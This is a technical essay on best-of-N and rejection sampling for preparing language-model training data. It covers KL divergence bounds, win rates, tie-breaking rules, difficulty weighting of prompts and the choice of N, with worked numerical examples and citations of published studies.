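Accepting at least one response per prompt, even when all of them score poorly, makes more sense with a learned reward on open-ended tasks than with a verifier. A low score from a learned reward doesn't mean that a response is wrong, and the best of several mediocre responses may still be better than what the model usually gives. When a response fails a verifier, training on it only makes the model more likely to produce similar failures.

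Dropping failed prompts has a drawback, because it removes the prompts the model handles worst. It also removes the limit that a small N places on selection. A rule that always accepts at least one of the N responses can make a response at most N times as likely as under the reference policy. If the rule may accept none, the accepted responses are conditional on at least one passing, and each passing response becomes 1/p times as likely, where p is the probability that a sampled response to that prompt passes, so the increase can exceed a factor of N.

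At a pass rate of 0.01, that factor is 100, and the accepted distribution has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6, from the reference policy. The divergence is the same at any N, including N = 1. N affects only how often a response is accepted for the prompt, which is 1% of the time at N = 1, 8% at N = 8 and 47% at N = 64. If the rule had to accept one response even when none was correct, best-of-8 on the same prompt would return a correct response 8% of the time and have a divergence of only 0.09.

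A developer who drops failed prompts can't rely on a small N to prevent large changes. For a prompt with pass rate p, the divergence is log(1/p), which is 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30 for the three prompts in the example. Averaged over the accepted data, it is 0.45 when the rule keeps every correct response and 0.82 when it keeps at most one per prompt, because keeping at most one gives the hard prompt more weight.

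### Sampling until a response passes

Rewind-and-repeat avoids both forced acceptances and dropped prompts by sampling until a response reaches the threshold. If w is the probability that a single draw does so, then, as Beirami and colleagues derive, the selection policy is π_ref(y)/w for responses at or above the threshold and zero for the rest. Its three main properties are

KL = log(1/w), win rate = 1 − w/2, average number of draws = 1/w.

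The KL divergence follows because every accepted response becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/w. For the win rate, an accepted response beats every response below the threshold, and those responses have total probability 1 − w under the reference policy. It beats the remaining responses half the time, because they come from the same distribution as it does. The number of draws is the expected waiting time for an event of probability w.

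Beirami and colleagues also show how to estimate the divergence without knowing w. If the M-th draw is the first to pass, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero when M = 1. The average over many runs approaches log(1/w). The term 1/i appears only if the first i draws all fail, which has probability (1 − w)^i, so the expected estimate is the sum of (1 − w)^i / i over all i, which equals log(1/w). For three runs that stop at the first, third and fourth draws, the estimates are 0, 1.5 and 1.83, which average 1.11.

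The formulas allow a direct comparison with best-of-4 for continuous rewards.

| Rule | Average draws | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Rewind-and-repeat, same draws | 4 | 0.88 | 1.39 |
| Rewind-and-repeat, same win rate | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Rewind-and-repeat, same divergence | 1.9 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

At the same win rate, rewind-and-repeat has a higher divergence than best-of-N because a threshold treats a response that barely passes the same as the best one, and excludes a response that barely fails. Best-of-N increases probability gradually with rank. In both examples where Beirami and colleagues plot win rate against divergence, best-of-N comes close to the best possible trade-off and rewind-and-repeat does worse.

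A developer preparing training data pays for the draws only once, so the extra divergence may matter more than the savings in computation.

Unlimited sampling is impractical for training data. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 needs 100 draws on average, and sampling never ends for a prompt the model cannot solve. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) allows five tries per prompt and drops the prompt if no response passes a filter. It reports the average number of tries and the number of dropped prompts. With this limit, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 is dropped 59% of the time.

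Rewind-and-repeat with a limit of N tries produces the same dataset, on average, as drawing N responses and keeping one passing response at random, but it stops earlier. For the three prompts with pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and a limit of eight, it needs 1.1, 2.0 and 5.7 draws on average, or 8.8 in total instead of 24. However, it leaves only one passing response, so it can't select a better one if some correct responses are better than others.

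### Setting the mix of prompts by difficulty

Many recipes deliberately change the mix of prompts. *DART-Math* (2024) observes that most earlier work drew the same number of candidates for every question and so unintentionally favoured easy ones. Its Uniform version keeps sampling until every question has the same number of correct solutions. This extends rewind-and-repeat, which stops at the first success. Collecting four correct solutions takes about 4 draws on average at a pass rate of 0.9 and 40 at 0.1. Another version, Prop2Diff, collects more solutions for harder questions.

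*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead samples every problem twice, then draws ten more samples for problems with no correct solution and another hundred for those still unsolved. It keeps the correct solutions from each round. The paper describes this as balancing easy and hard problems, but these sample counts can leave hard problems with more correct solutions than easy ones. A problem with a pass rate of 0.1 ends up with 3.8 correct solutions on average, compared with 1.9 for a problem with a pass rate of 0.9.

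Other recipes discard prompts. Rastogi and colleagues used only 10% of the data from questions that the model had solved four times out of four, which cut those questions' share of the correct solutions from 80% to about 29%. They saved the 31,470 unsolved questions for a later stage of reinforcement learning, which used up to 64 attempts per question on harder problems. In *EmbodiedMind*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made similar choices for a model that plans robot actions. They trained on prompts that the base model sometimes solved, added a controlled share of those it always solved, and left those it never solved for reinforcement learning.

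*SlimSearcher* (2026) is stricter with easy prompts. It runs a web-research agent four times on each question, discards questions with zero or four successes, and keeps one successful run for each remaining question. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) starts with 45,792 mathematics problems and keeps the 32,737 that the model solved at most once in four attempts. It then draws eight new responses to each and keeps only the correct ones. The new draws matter because the first four attempts gave at most one correct solution per problem.

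Applying these rules to the same three pass rates gives very different datasets.

| Recipe | Pass rate 0.9 | Pass rate 0.5 | Pass rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct response, N = 8 | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 36% | 52% | 12% |
| *DART-Math*, Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* | 24% | 28% | 48% |
| *SlimSearcher* | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| *From Noise to Diversity* | 1% | 61% | 37% |

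Four attempts give a noisy estimate of a question's difficulty. The *SlimSearcher* filter keeps about 34% of questions with a pass rate of 0.9, because at least one of the four attempts fails. It also removes about 66% of questions with a pass rate of 0.1, which are hard but solvable, because all four attempts fail.

Accepted responses to hard prompts are also more likely to be flawed. A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts some responses that reached it by luck or bad reasoning. If a model solves an easy problem properly 80% of the time and gets it right by luck 1% of the time, about one accepted response in 80 is lucky. If it solves a hard problem properly 1% of the time and by luck 1% of the time, half of the accepted responses are lucky, and drawing more samples doesn't change that share. Giving hard prompts more weight therefore brings in more faulty reasoning. A prompt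 with a wrong reference answer is worse, because a recipe that keeps sampling until something passes will eventually accept a response that makes the same mistake.

The share of faulty solutions can be very high. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) used GPT-5.4 to check 195 solutions to hard geometry problems, all with the correct final answer. The checker judged only 12 to be supported by the given premises, and human reviewers agreed with it on all 20 verdicts they examined. Yue and Qu picked the solutions for the audit, one per problem, so the 6% that passed is not an estimate for all correct answers. About an eighth of the rejections also involved facts about the diagram that the text did not settle. Even so, I would not want to give such problems more weight by accepting several responses to each without checking the reasoning first.

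### Experiments on how many responses to keep

Yue and Qu also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct solutions, using three selection rules. One kept every correct solution that was complete and of acceptable length, another kept only the solution that a trained verifier scored highest, and the third used a targeted mixture. Keeping every solution gave 60.1% accuracy on 386 easy and medium problems, and the targeted mixture gave 42.9% on 184 hard ones. Repeating the training with a different random seed gave 55.7% and 37.0%, respectively.

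Changing the seed reduced the number of problems solved by 17 on the first test and 11 on the second. The paper reports that even the same trained model's score could vary by about three points depending on how the software grouped the test problems into batches. A single run can't establish that one of these rules is better than another unless the difference is considerably larger than these variations.

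They eventually accepted up to four solutions for each hard problem and up to two for each easy or medium one. The training set contained 4,901 solutions to 2,556 problems. The limits would have allowed 7,572, so many problems had too few suitable solutions to reach them. Over three training seeds, the model trained on this set averaged 57.3% on the easy and medium problems and 39.0% on the hard ones, close to the two-run averages of 57.9% and 39.9% for the simpler rules.

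The new rule did better when the model answered each problem 16 times and a verifier-weighted vote chose the answer. Accuracy on the hard problems was 56.5%, compared with 53.4% for an earlier model trained partly on a larger model's solutions. Yue and Qu call these gains the most consistent among the changes they tried on the 7-billion-parameter model. But the rule also changed the lengths and sources of the chosen solutions, so the gain may not come from the number of solutions it kept.

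Another planned experiment would have trained only on problems with one or two correct solutions in the sampled pool. The training was cancelled after the pool was expanded to 1,050 problems and only 84 were suitable, with 186 correct solutions in total. Hard prompts can be too scarce for a reweighting scheme to use.

*DART-Math* offers a cleaner comparison because its two versions differ mainly in how they distribute solutions between easy and hard questions. With DeepSeekMath-7B as the starting model, Uniform averaged 49.2% over six mathematics tests, and Prop2Diff, which favours hard questions, averaged 49.4%. Prop2Diff scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (53.6% against 52.9%), and lower on the easier GSM8K (86.8% against 88.2%). Once every question has enough correct solutions, giving hard questions a larger share seems to raise accuracy on hard tests and lower it on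 easy ones, with little effect on the average.

In *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, a model already trained on multi-turn dialogues made only marginal gains when fine-tuned directly on the difficulty-weighted solutions. Merging the two datasets worked better. This result is about how to combine the data and gives little support to the weighting itself.

Lambert's companion code includes a random control for each of his two rules. It compares the best response per prompt with a random response per prompt, and the top K responses overall with K random ones. The first comparison isolates the effect of choosing better responses, since both datasets contain one response to each prompt. In the second comparison, the datasets also differ in their mix of prompts. A fairer control would keep the number of responses that the top-K rule selected for each prompt, but choose them at random. In the five-prompt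 example, that means two random responses to prompt 3, one each to prompts 1, 2 and 4, and none to prompt 5.

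## Breaking ties between equally scored responses

When a verifier passes three of a prompt's four responses and only one can be accepted, a tie rule determines which one. The tie rule can change which kind of correct response the model learns to write, but not how often the accepted response is correct.

### Where ties come from

Verifiers produce the most ties because they assign one of only two rewards. When Rastogi and colleagues sampled four solutions to each exam question, all four were correct on 67,247 questions. A developer who wanted only one solution per question would have needed a tie rule for each of those questions.

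Judge models also produce many ties, even on scales that look fine-grained. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a GPT-5 judge scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two thirds of comparisons between responses were ties, and on 99% of prompts the top response tied with at least one other. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) compared three judges and five scoring formats and found that the number of ties depended on the format, not the judge.

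The judge can detect differences between the responses in many of these ties. When the GPT-5 judge compared two responses directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% on the same 7,000 pairs. On pairs where the scores had tied but the reference labels had not, the direct comparison agreed with the labels 78.5% of the time. A developer with a tie-prone judge should probably try direct comparison before worrying about the tie rule. However, *The Format is the Filter* found that judges comparing responses side by side were biased by the order of the responses.

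Duplicates also cause ties, since two copies of the same text normally get the same score. The rule can accept either copy without changing the result, but removing duplicates before choosing does change it.

### Why the earlier formula fails

Beirami and colleagues derive the best-of-N formula by assuming that no two responses have the same reward. They call this assumption "fairly non-restrictive", but it fails on almost every prompt when the reward comes from a verifier.

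Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt:

- A, a long correct solution, with probability 0.3
- B, a short correct solution, with probability 0.1
- C, a wrong answer, with probability 0.6

The verifier passes A and B. Best-of-4 returns C only if all four draws are C, which has probability 0.6⁴ = 0.1296. For A and B, F is 1 and F⁻ is 0.6, so F⁴ − (F⁻)⁴ gives 0.8704 for each. The three probabilities add up to 1.87.

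The version that sums over copies of a response gives 0.5265 for A and 0.1105 for B, and its probabilities for all responses add up to 0.77. The missing 0.2334 is the probability that the four draws include both A and B, the only case that requires a tie rule.

### Choosing at random among the tied draws

The most common convention is to choose at random among the draws with the top reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes this rule in its definition of best-of-N.

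To derive the resulting policy, group the responses by reward. The group containing y has probability F(y) − F⁻(y) under the reference policy. By the same argument as for distinct rewards, the top reward among the N draws is y's reward with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N. Each tied draw is a sample from the reference policy restricted to the group, so a randomly chosen one is y with probability π_ref(y) / (F(y) − F⁻(y)). Multiplying the two gives

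π_sel(y) = π_ref(y) · (F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N) / (F(y) − F⁻(y)).

If y is the only response with its reward, F(y) − F⁻(y) equals π_ref(y) and the formula reduces to the earlier one. When responses tie, the fraction is the same for all of them, so they keep their reference proportions. In the example, A and B both become 2.176 times as likely, rising to 0.6528 and 0.2176, so A is still three times as likely as B.

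### Taking the first tied draw

Much code does not break ties at random. Python's `max` function, for example, returns the first of several equal maxima. This gives the same policy as random choice if the model drew the candidates independently and they are still in the order it drew them.

To see why, consider the event that draw number i is y and the rule accepts it. The i − 1 earlier draws must all score strictly lower, and the N − i later draws must score no higher. The probability of this is F⁻(y)^(i−1) · π_ref(y) · F(y)^(N−i), and summing over the N positions gives

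π_sel(y) = π_ref(y) · Σ_{i=1}^{N} F⁻(y)^(i−1) · F(y)^(N−i).

Multiplying the sum by F − F⁻ leaves only F^N − F⁻^N, so this equals the random-choice formula. For A, it is 0.3 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216) = 0.6528.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024), which introduces a method for training a model to imitate best-of-N, derives an equivalent sum for rewards without ties. It notes that any strict ordering can separate responses with equal rewards. F and F⁻ must then be computed from that ordering. Using the tied rewards in the formula instead gives the policy that breaks ties at random, even if the code picks, for example, the shortest of the tied responses.

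The equivalence extends to any rule that depends only on rewards and positions, such as taking the last tied draw. Once we know which positions hold the tied draws, the texts in those positions are still independent samples from the same restricted distribution.

Choosing the first of the tied responses biases the selection if their order depends on the texts. If a pipeline sorts candidates from shortest to longest, this rule picks the shortest of the tied responses. Software that saves responses as they finish generating can introduce the same bias by accident, since short ones tend to finish first.

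### Ranking the texts in a fixed order

Amini and colleagues break ties by ranking all possible texts in advance, first by reward and then, where rewards are equal, by an arbitrary fixed order such as alphabetical order. No two different texts can then tie, so the formula for distinct rewards applies again, with F and F⁻ measuring position in this combined ranking.

This makes the mathematics work, but an arbitrary order can still have a systematic effect. In the earlier train journey example, the verifier passed the bare answer "2 hours 15 minutes." and a worked answer beginning "14:50 to 16:50". If the tie-break rule selects the later text in alphabetical order, it always selects the bare answer over the worked one, because "2" comes after "1".

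With A, B and C, a tie-breaking rule can rank the two correct responses, A and B, in two ways. If the shorter response wins ties, B beats A whenever both appear, so B is selected with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.3439. If the likelier response wins, A beats B and is selected with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.7599.

Another option is to remove duplicates and choose uniformly among the distinct texts. This selects A whenever it is the only correct response drawn, and half the time when both appear, for a total probability of 0.5265 + 0.2334/2 = 0.6432.

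| Tie rule | A (long) | B (short) | C (wrong) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random among tied draws | 0.6528 | 0.2176 | 0.1296 | 0.478 |
| First tied draw, original order | 0.6528 | 0.2176 | 0.1296 | 0.478 |
| Uniform over distinct texts | 0.6432 | 0.2272 | 0.1296 | 0.478 |
| Shortest wins | 0.5265 | 0.3439 | 0.1296 | 0.522 |
| Likeliest wins | 0.7599 | 0.1105 | 0.1296 | 0.519 |

Removing duplicates has little effect here because N is only 4. At N = 16, both correct texts usually appear, so removing duplicates before choosing gives A a probability of 0.59 and B 0.41, while choosing at random among all the draws still gives 0.75 and 0.25. The two rules are the same for long responses that never repeat exactly, unless the pipeline treats similar texts as duplicates.

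The same distinction applies to random numbers added to scores to break ties. A new random number for each draw gives a random choice among draws. A number computed from the text, such as a hash, is the same for every copy, which creates a fixed order. Averaging over all such orders gives the uniform rule over distinct texts, under which A has probability 0.6432, halfway between its probabilities under "shortest wins" and "likeliest wins".

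### Random choice gives the smallest divergence

Every rule in the table gives the same expected reward, 0.8704 (counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0), and the same win rate according to the verifier, 0.735. Both depend only on how often the accepted response passes, so they are the same even though one tie rule returns the short solution three times as often as another.

The KL divergence does depend on the tie rule, and random choice among draws minimises it. To prove this, let w be a reward group's probability under the reference policy and m its probability after selection. Let t(y) and s(y) be the shares of response y within its group before and after selection. Then π_ref(y) = w·t(y) and π_sel(y) = m·s(y), and the logarithm of their ratio splits into two parts:

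KL(π_sel ‖ π_ref) = Σ m · log(m/w) + Σ m · KL(s ‖ t),

where both sums run over reward groups. Every rule that accepts a top-reward draw has m = F^N − F⁻^N, so the first sum is the same for all of them. The second sum is never negative, and it is zero only if tied responses keep their reference proportions.

In the example, the first sum is 0.478. Preferring the shortest response adds 0.044, and preferring the most likely adds 0.041. Preferring the most likely response moves the policy further than random choice does because it takes probability away from the less common correct answers.

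If the developer wants shorter solutions, breaking ties in their favor can be better than choosing at random, even though getting them requires a larger divergence.

### With a verifier, N changes only which prompts contribute

Suppose the developer uses a verifier, breaks ties at random and drops prompts on which every response fails. If the pass rate is p, a passing response has F = 1 and F⁻ = 1 − p, so the probability that the procedure accepts y is

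π_ref(y) · (1 − (1 − p)^N) / p.

The prompt yields a response with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Dividing by this gives the distribution of the accepted response on prompts that yield one:

π_sel(y) = π_ref(y) / p.

The mix of accepted responses does not depend on N. In the example, 75% are A and 25% are B whether the developer draws one response or a thousand. Raising N only makes the prompt contribute to the dataset more often, from 40% of the time with N = 1 to 87% with N = 4 and 98% with N = 8.

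With this procedure, drawing 64 responses instead of 8 adds solutions to prompts that would otherwise have had none, which are mostly hard ones, but doesn't find better solutions to a given prompt. If a model trained on the larger run performs better, the likely reason is the different set of prompts. This doesn't hold if the procedure must accept a response even when all of them fail, or if the tie rule depends on the text of the responses.

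### Keeping the shortest passing response

A common deliberate tie rule is to prefer short responses. *SimCT* (2026) used it to prepare training data for small models that would later learn from a larger model's token probabilities. The larger model wrote eight responses to each mathematics or programming prompt. If several passed an answer check or the supplied tests, the pipeline standardised their formatting and kept the shortest. The stated purpose was to reduce verbosity and the larger model's incidental style. For Kimi k1.5, Moonshot AI used the same idea, which it called "shortest rejection sampling", to teach a model to reason in fewer tokens.

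With this rule, N matters again because a larger set of passing responses usually contains a shorter one. The table shows the average share of a prompt's passing responses that are longer than the selected one, assuming no two have the same length.

| Pass rate | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 56% | 85% |

At N = 8, the rule greatly shortens the selected responses to easy prompts but barely changes the length of those to hard prompts, which usually have only one passing response. This difference may suit a developer who wants brief answers to easy questions and full reasoning on hard ones, but it is a side effect of the pass rate. With a larger N, the rule shortens responses to hard prompts too.

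Keeping the shortest response also makes the KL divergence grow with N. At a pass rate of 0.5, the divergence is 1.23 at N = 8 and 3.17 at N = 64, while random choice gives 0.69 at every N.

The main danger of keeping the shortest passing response is that it may have skipped the reasoning. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt pass, and one in five of those is a lucky guess that is shorter than any proper solution. Choosing at random among the passing responses selects a guess 20% of the time, whatever N is. With eight samples, keeping the shortest passing response selects a guess 57% of the time, because any guess among the eight will be shorter than the proper solutions. Keeping the longest would select a guess only 1% of the time, though it would also favour padding.

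*SimCT* extends the rule to prompts without a full answer check. For these prompts, a response only has to pass filters, such as having a complete final answer in the expected format. Selection is riskier here because a short wrong answer can pass these filters as easily as a short correct one.

Experiments with other training methods support restricting the preference for short responses to correct ones. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward for brevity. Giving that reward only to correct answers led to higher accuracy and shorter responses than giving it to all answers. The paper's explanation is that when all answers can get the brevity reward, a short wrong answer can receive about as much total reward as a long correct one.

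*ShorterBetter* (2025), also a reinforcement learning study, found a more severe failure, with training collapsing within 100 steps in two tests. The method normally uses the length of the shortest correct response as its target, or the average length if none is correct. One test removed the reward for correctness and always used the shortest response's length as the target. The other kept the reward for correctness but used the shortest response's length whenever all the responses were wrong.

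The second test matters for best-of-N because failing responses also tie with each other. If the code must select one response per prompt and breaks ties by choosing the shortest, it will select the shortest wrong answer whenever all N fail. SFT on a fixed dataset may not collapse as reinforcement learning did, but there is no reason to train on those wrong answers. Dropping prompts with no passing response before applying the length rule removes them.

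The rule may also save fewer tokens than methods that train on wrong answers as well. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) trained models to prefer the shorter response in each pair. Responses became shorter while accuracy stayed acceptable, but most of the reduction came from incorrect responses, which had been much longer. A rule that keeps only passing responses gives the model no examples of shorter incorrect responses.

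### Preferring variety or a second score

A developer worried about repetitive data may prefer the rarest of the tied responses. In the A, B, C example, B is both the shortest and the rarest, so "rarest wins" gives the same probabilities as "shortest wins".

Solutions that use the same method usually differ in wording, so the pipeline has to group them by something broader than their exact text. Yuan and colleagues kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. If the pipeline can accept only one response per prompt, it can pick a method at random from those used in the tied responses, then pick a solution that uses that method.

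Suppose 45% of a model's responses solve a problem correctly by algebra, 5% solve it by trial and error, and the rest fail. If N = 8 and prompts with no correct response are dropped, choosing at random among the correct responses selects trial and error 10% of the time. Choosing with equal probability between the methods that appear in the correct responses raises this to 17%, and always preferring the rarer method raises it to 34%. As with brevity, a solution may be rare because its reasoning is wrong, so selecting for variety requires checking the reasoning as well as the answer.

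Some rules break ties to increase variety across the whole dataset, for instance by choosing the response least similar to those already accepted. The choice then depends on the other prompts and the order in which the pipeline processes them, so such a rule doesn't define a policy for a single prompt.

A reward model can also break ties among the responses that a verifier passes. On the train question, it would choose the worked answer, whereas a length rule would choose the bare one. This is ordinary best-of-N with a ranking that puts passing first and the reward model's score second. Increasing N then selects more strongly for high scores, including those that are high by mistake.

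### Ties in majority voting

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) offers a rare direct check of a tie convention, but for majority voting rather than best-of-N sampling. In majority voting, the model answers a multiple-choice question several times, and the most frequent answer wins without any use of a reward. Ties occur when two answers receive the same number of votes.

The study tested models on questions about videos. Its code broke ties in favour of the answer that appeared first, which the researchers confirmed on all 1,837 questions in one test set, with 16 answers per question. The vote was tied on 49 questions, and choosing the alphabetically first option instead would have changed the result on 26 of them.

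If the samples are independent, the paper's tie-breaking rule amounts to a coin flip, because two answers with equal numbers of votes are equally likely to have appeared first. The rule is therefore fairer than the paper suggests by calling it an artifact of sampling order. Consistent with this, the study found that the rule never changed how often option A won by more than 0.6 percentage points compared with random tie-breaking.

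The researchers then used three tie rules to recalculate how much worse a weak video model did than the majority vote when choosing among the sampled answers. The weak model was significantly worse under every rule, but the gap varied by up to 1.23 points. They therefore decline to rank results that differ by less than about 1.2 points. Ties affected only about 4% to 6% of the questions in these comparisons. Best-of-N with a verifier can produce ties on most prompts, so the tie rule could influence the training data much more.

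### What to record

If the scorer produces ties, the record should specify the tie rule and whether it applies to failing responses as well as passing ones. Without the rule, "We kept the best of eight responses" could describe several selection policies. If the rule uses length, the record should also specify whether the pipeline counted characters or tokens, and whether it counted them before or after standardising the format.

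The record should also give the order of the candidates at selection. Taking the "first maximum" amounts to choosing randomly among tied responses if the candidates are in sampling order, but it favors shorter or longer responses if an earlier step sorted them by length. If the pipeline removed duplicates, the record should specify whether it did so before or after selection and what counted as a duplicate.

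The developer should report the share of prompts on which at least two different texts tied for the top reward. Ties between identical texts don't count, because choosing between them changes nothing. If the developer saves all N candidates with their scores, anyone can rerun the selection with a different tie rule and count how many accepted responses change, without generating new ones.

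## Choosing N when the score can be trusted

After settling how to select responses and break ties, a developer still has to choose N. If a higher score always means a better response, extra candidates never lower the expected quality of the result. The choice then depends on how much each extra candidate adds, how far it moves the policy and what it costs. (With an imperfect score, the true reward can fall as N grows.)

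### What a larger N buys

Two formulas limit how much best-of-N can change:

KL(π_sel ‖ π_ref) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

win rate ≤ N/(N + 1)

Both are exact when rewards vary continuously. The win rate compares the best of N draws from the reference policy with one more draw from the same policy. Each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest, so the additional draw wins with probability 1/(N + 1).

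Selection multiplies a response's probability by N·F^(N−1), where F is the response's rank, so the KL divergence is the average of log N + (N − 1)·log F over accepted responses. For an accepted response, F behaves like the largest of N random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average of log F is −1/N.

| N | KL at most | Win rate at most | Average gain if rewards are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.800 | 1.03 standard deviations |
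| 16 | 1.84 | 0.941 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.985 | 2.34 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.996 | 2.83 |

The last column shows how far the selected response's average reward is above the model's mean, assuming rewards are normally distributed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) approximates this gain as σ·√(2 log N), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The approximation grows very slowly with N and overstates the gain at these values of N.

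The win rate rises little after N = 16, partly because the opponent is a single ordinary response. Increasing N further still improves the selected response. With continuous rewards, a best-of-64 response beats a separate best-of-16 response 64/(64 + 16) = 80% of the time, as often as best-of-4 beats one ordinary response. The improvements do get smaller. For normal rewards, increasing N from 4 to 16 raises the expected reward by 0.74 standard deviations, from 16 to 64 by 0.58, and from 64 to 256 by 0.48.

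With a verifier, the gains from increasing N can level off much sooner. If the pass rate is p, all N responses fail with probability (1 − p)^N. This is roughly e^(−Np) when p is small, so about 3/p draws give a 95% chance of a passing response. At a pass rate of 0.5, four draws give a 94% chance.

The divergence also grows slowly with N. In the experiments OpenAI describes in *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of around 10 before the true reward began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 draws per prompt to reach that divergence.

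### A bound that researchers treated as exact

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues gave the KL divergence of their best-of-N policies as log N − (N − 1)/N and said they had computed it analytically. OpenAI's 2022 post stated that the formula is exact when the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. A language model never strictly meets this condition, because every text it can produce has positive probability. Several later papers still treated the formula as exact when they plotted reward against KL.

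Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their proof represents each response as a segment of the line from 0 to 1. In the continuous case, selection multiplies the probability at position v by N·v^(N−1), which rises along the segment. A single response has only one factor, the average over its segment. Averaging evens out the differences between the two policies, so it can lower the divergence but never raise it.

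In their example with two equally likely outputs, the exact divergence at N = 4 is 0.459, while the formula gives 0.636. The win rate is 0.719, compared with a bound of 0.800. At N = 64, the exact divergence is 0.693, while the formula gives 3.17.

The mistake made best-of-N look worse than it was. A plot based on the formula would show a win rate of 0.719 at a divergence of 0.636, but the policy reaches that win rate at 0.459. Comparisons in which best-of-N already did well against reinforcement learning therefore still hold after the correction.

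### When the bound is close

Beirami and colleagues show that, for distinct rewards, the formula exceeds the exact divergence by at most

2N(N − 1) · Σ_y π_ref(y)².

The sum is the probability that two draws are the same response, so the whole expression is four times the expected number of identical pairs among the N draws. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 64 is at most 0.008. The error in the win-rate bound is even smaller, at most (N − 1)/2 times the same sum.

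Short factual answers are different because the model often gives the same answer in many samples. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris." 80% of the time, and that answer scores highest. As N grows, the divergence approaches log(1/0.8), or 0.22, because selection can only raise the answer's probability from 0.8 to 1. The formula gives 1.84 at N = 16 and keeps growing. Beirami and colleagues saw this pattern with Gemma 9B on prompts of this kind, where the formula was already too high at N of about 20. They chose the prompts to illustrate the effect, so the results don't show how common it is.

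The formula can be inaccurate even for long responses if their rewards can tie. When the tie rule chooses at random among the tied draws, the divergence depends only on how selection changes the probability of each reward. A verifier with a pass rate of 0.5 therefore gives the same divergence as the two-output example, 0.459 at N = 4 and at most 0.693 for any N, even if the responses are long proofs that never repeat. If the tie rule instead ranks both passing and failing proofs by length, and no two have the same length, the divergence at N = 4 rises to 0.636.

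### Why the bound holds for every tie rule

The proof by Beirami and colleagues assumes distinct rewards, but the limit on sets extends the KL bound to every rule that accepts exactly one of N draws. We can show this by ordering the responses by the factor by which the rule changes their probability, largest first. If the responses at the front of this order have total probability u under the reference policy, then by the limit on sets the selection policy gives them a total probability of at most 1 − (1 − u)^N.

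A policy that reached this limit at every u would change the probability at position u by the slope of the limit, N(1 − u)^(N−1). Its divergence would be

∫₀¹ N(1 − u)^(N−1) · log[ N(1 − u)^(N−1) ] du = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Any other policy within the limit gives less probability to the responses at the front. We can construct it from the limiting policy by moving probability from more favoured responses to less favoured ones. Each move brings the factors closer together and lowers the divergence, so no rule of this kind can exceed the bound.

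At N = 4, the five tie rules compared earlier for responses A, B and C have divergences from 0.478 to 0.522, all below the bound of 0.636. The bound doesn't depend on whether the selection favors good responses, since worst-of-N has the same bound as best-of-N.

The win-rate bound also holds for all these rules, because best-of-N passes any reward threshold at least as often as any other way of accepting one of N draws. But the KL bound can fail if a rule sometimes accepts none of the draws, for example when a developer drops prompts on which every response fails.

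### Estimating the divergence from selected responses

A developer who needs a closer figure than the bound can use an estimator that Beirami and colleagues propose. It requires only N and ε, the probability of the selected response under the reference policy:

d_N(ε) = (1 − ε)^N · [ log N + (N − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N ] + (1 − (1 − ε)^N) · log[ (1 − (1 − ε)^N) / ε ]

The formula treats the selected response as the best one the model can produce. The second term is that response's exact contribution to the divergence, and the first term applies the continuous formula to all other responses. The developer computes d_N(ε) for each selected response and averages the results over many prompts.

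In the two-output example, ε is 0.5 whichever output is selected, so the estimate at N = 4 is 0.499. This is closer to the exact value of 0.459 than the bound of 0.636 is. The estimate never exceeds the bound and nearly equals it when ε is tiny.

If ε is the probability of the model's highest-reward response, d_N(ε) is provably at least as large as the true divergence. The developer usually knows only the probability of the response that won. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate using this probability is, on average, still at least as large as the true divergence, and tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests were consistent with this. The estimate can vary a lot between batches if a rare, excellent response appears in some and not others.

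The calculation needs token probabilities at the same temperature and other settings that produced the candidates, so it won't work through an interface that returns only text. It also assumes distinct rewards. For a long proof that passes a verifier, ε is close to zero and the estimator returns nearly the full bound, even though random tie-breaking may give a much smaller divergence. The developer should use the pass rate instead. With P = 1 − (1 − p)^N, the exact divergence for a prompt is

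P·log(P/p) + (1 − P)·log[ (1 − P)/(1 − p) ].

Soft best-of-N, a related method, chooses among the N draws at random, with weights that rise exponentially with the reward. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives an estimator of this method's divergence and proves that its average is never below the true value. That result doesn't settle the conjecture about ordinary best-of-N.

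### How close best-of-N is to the best possible policy

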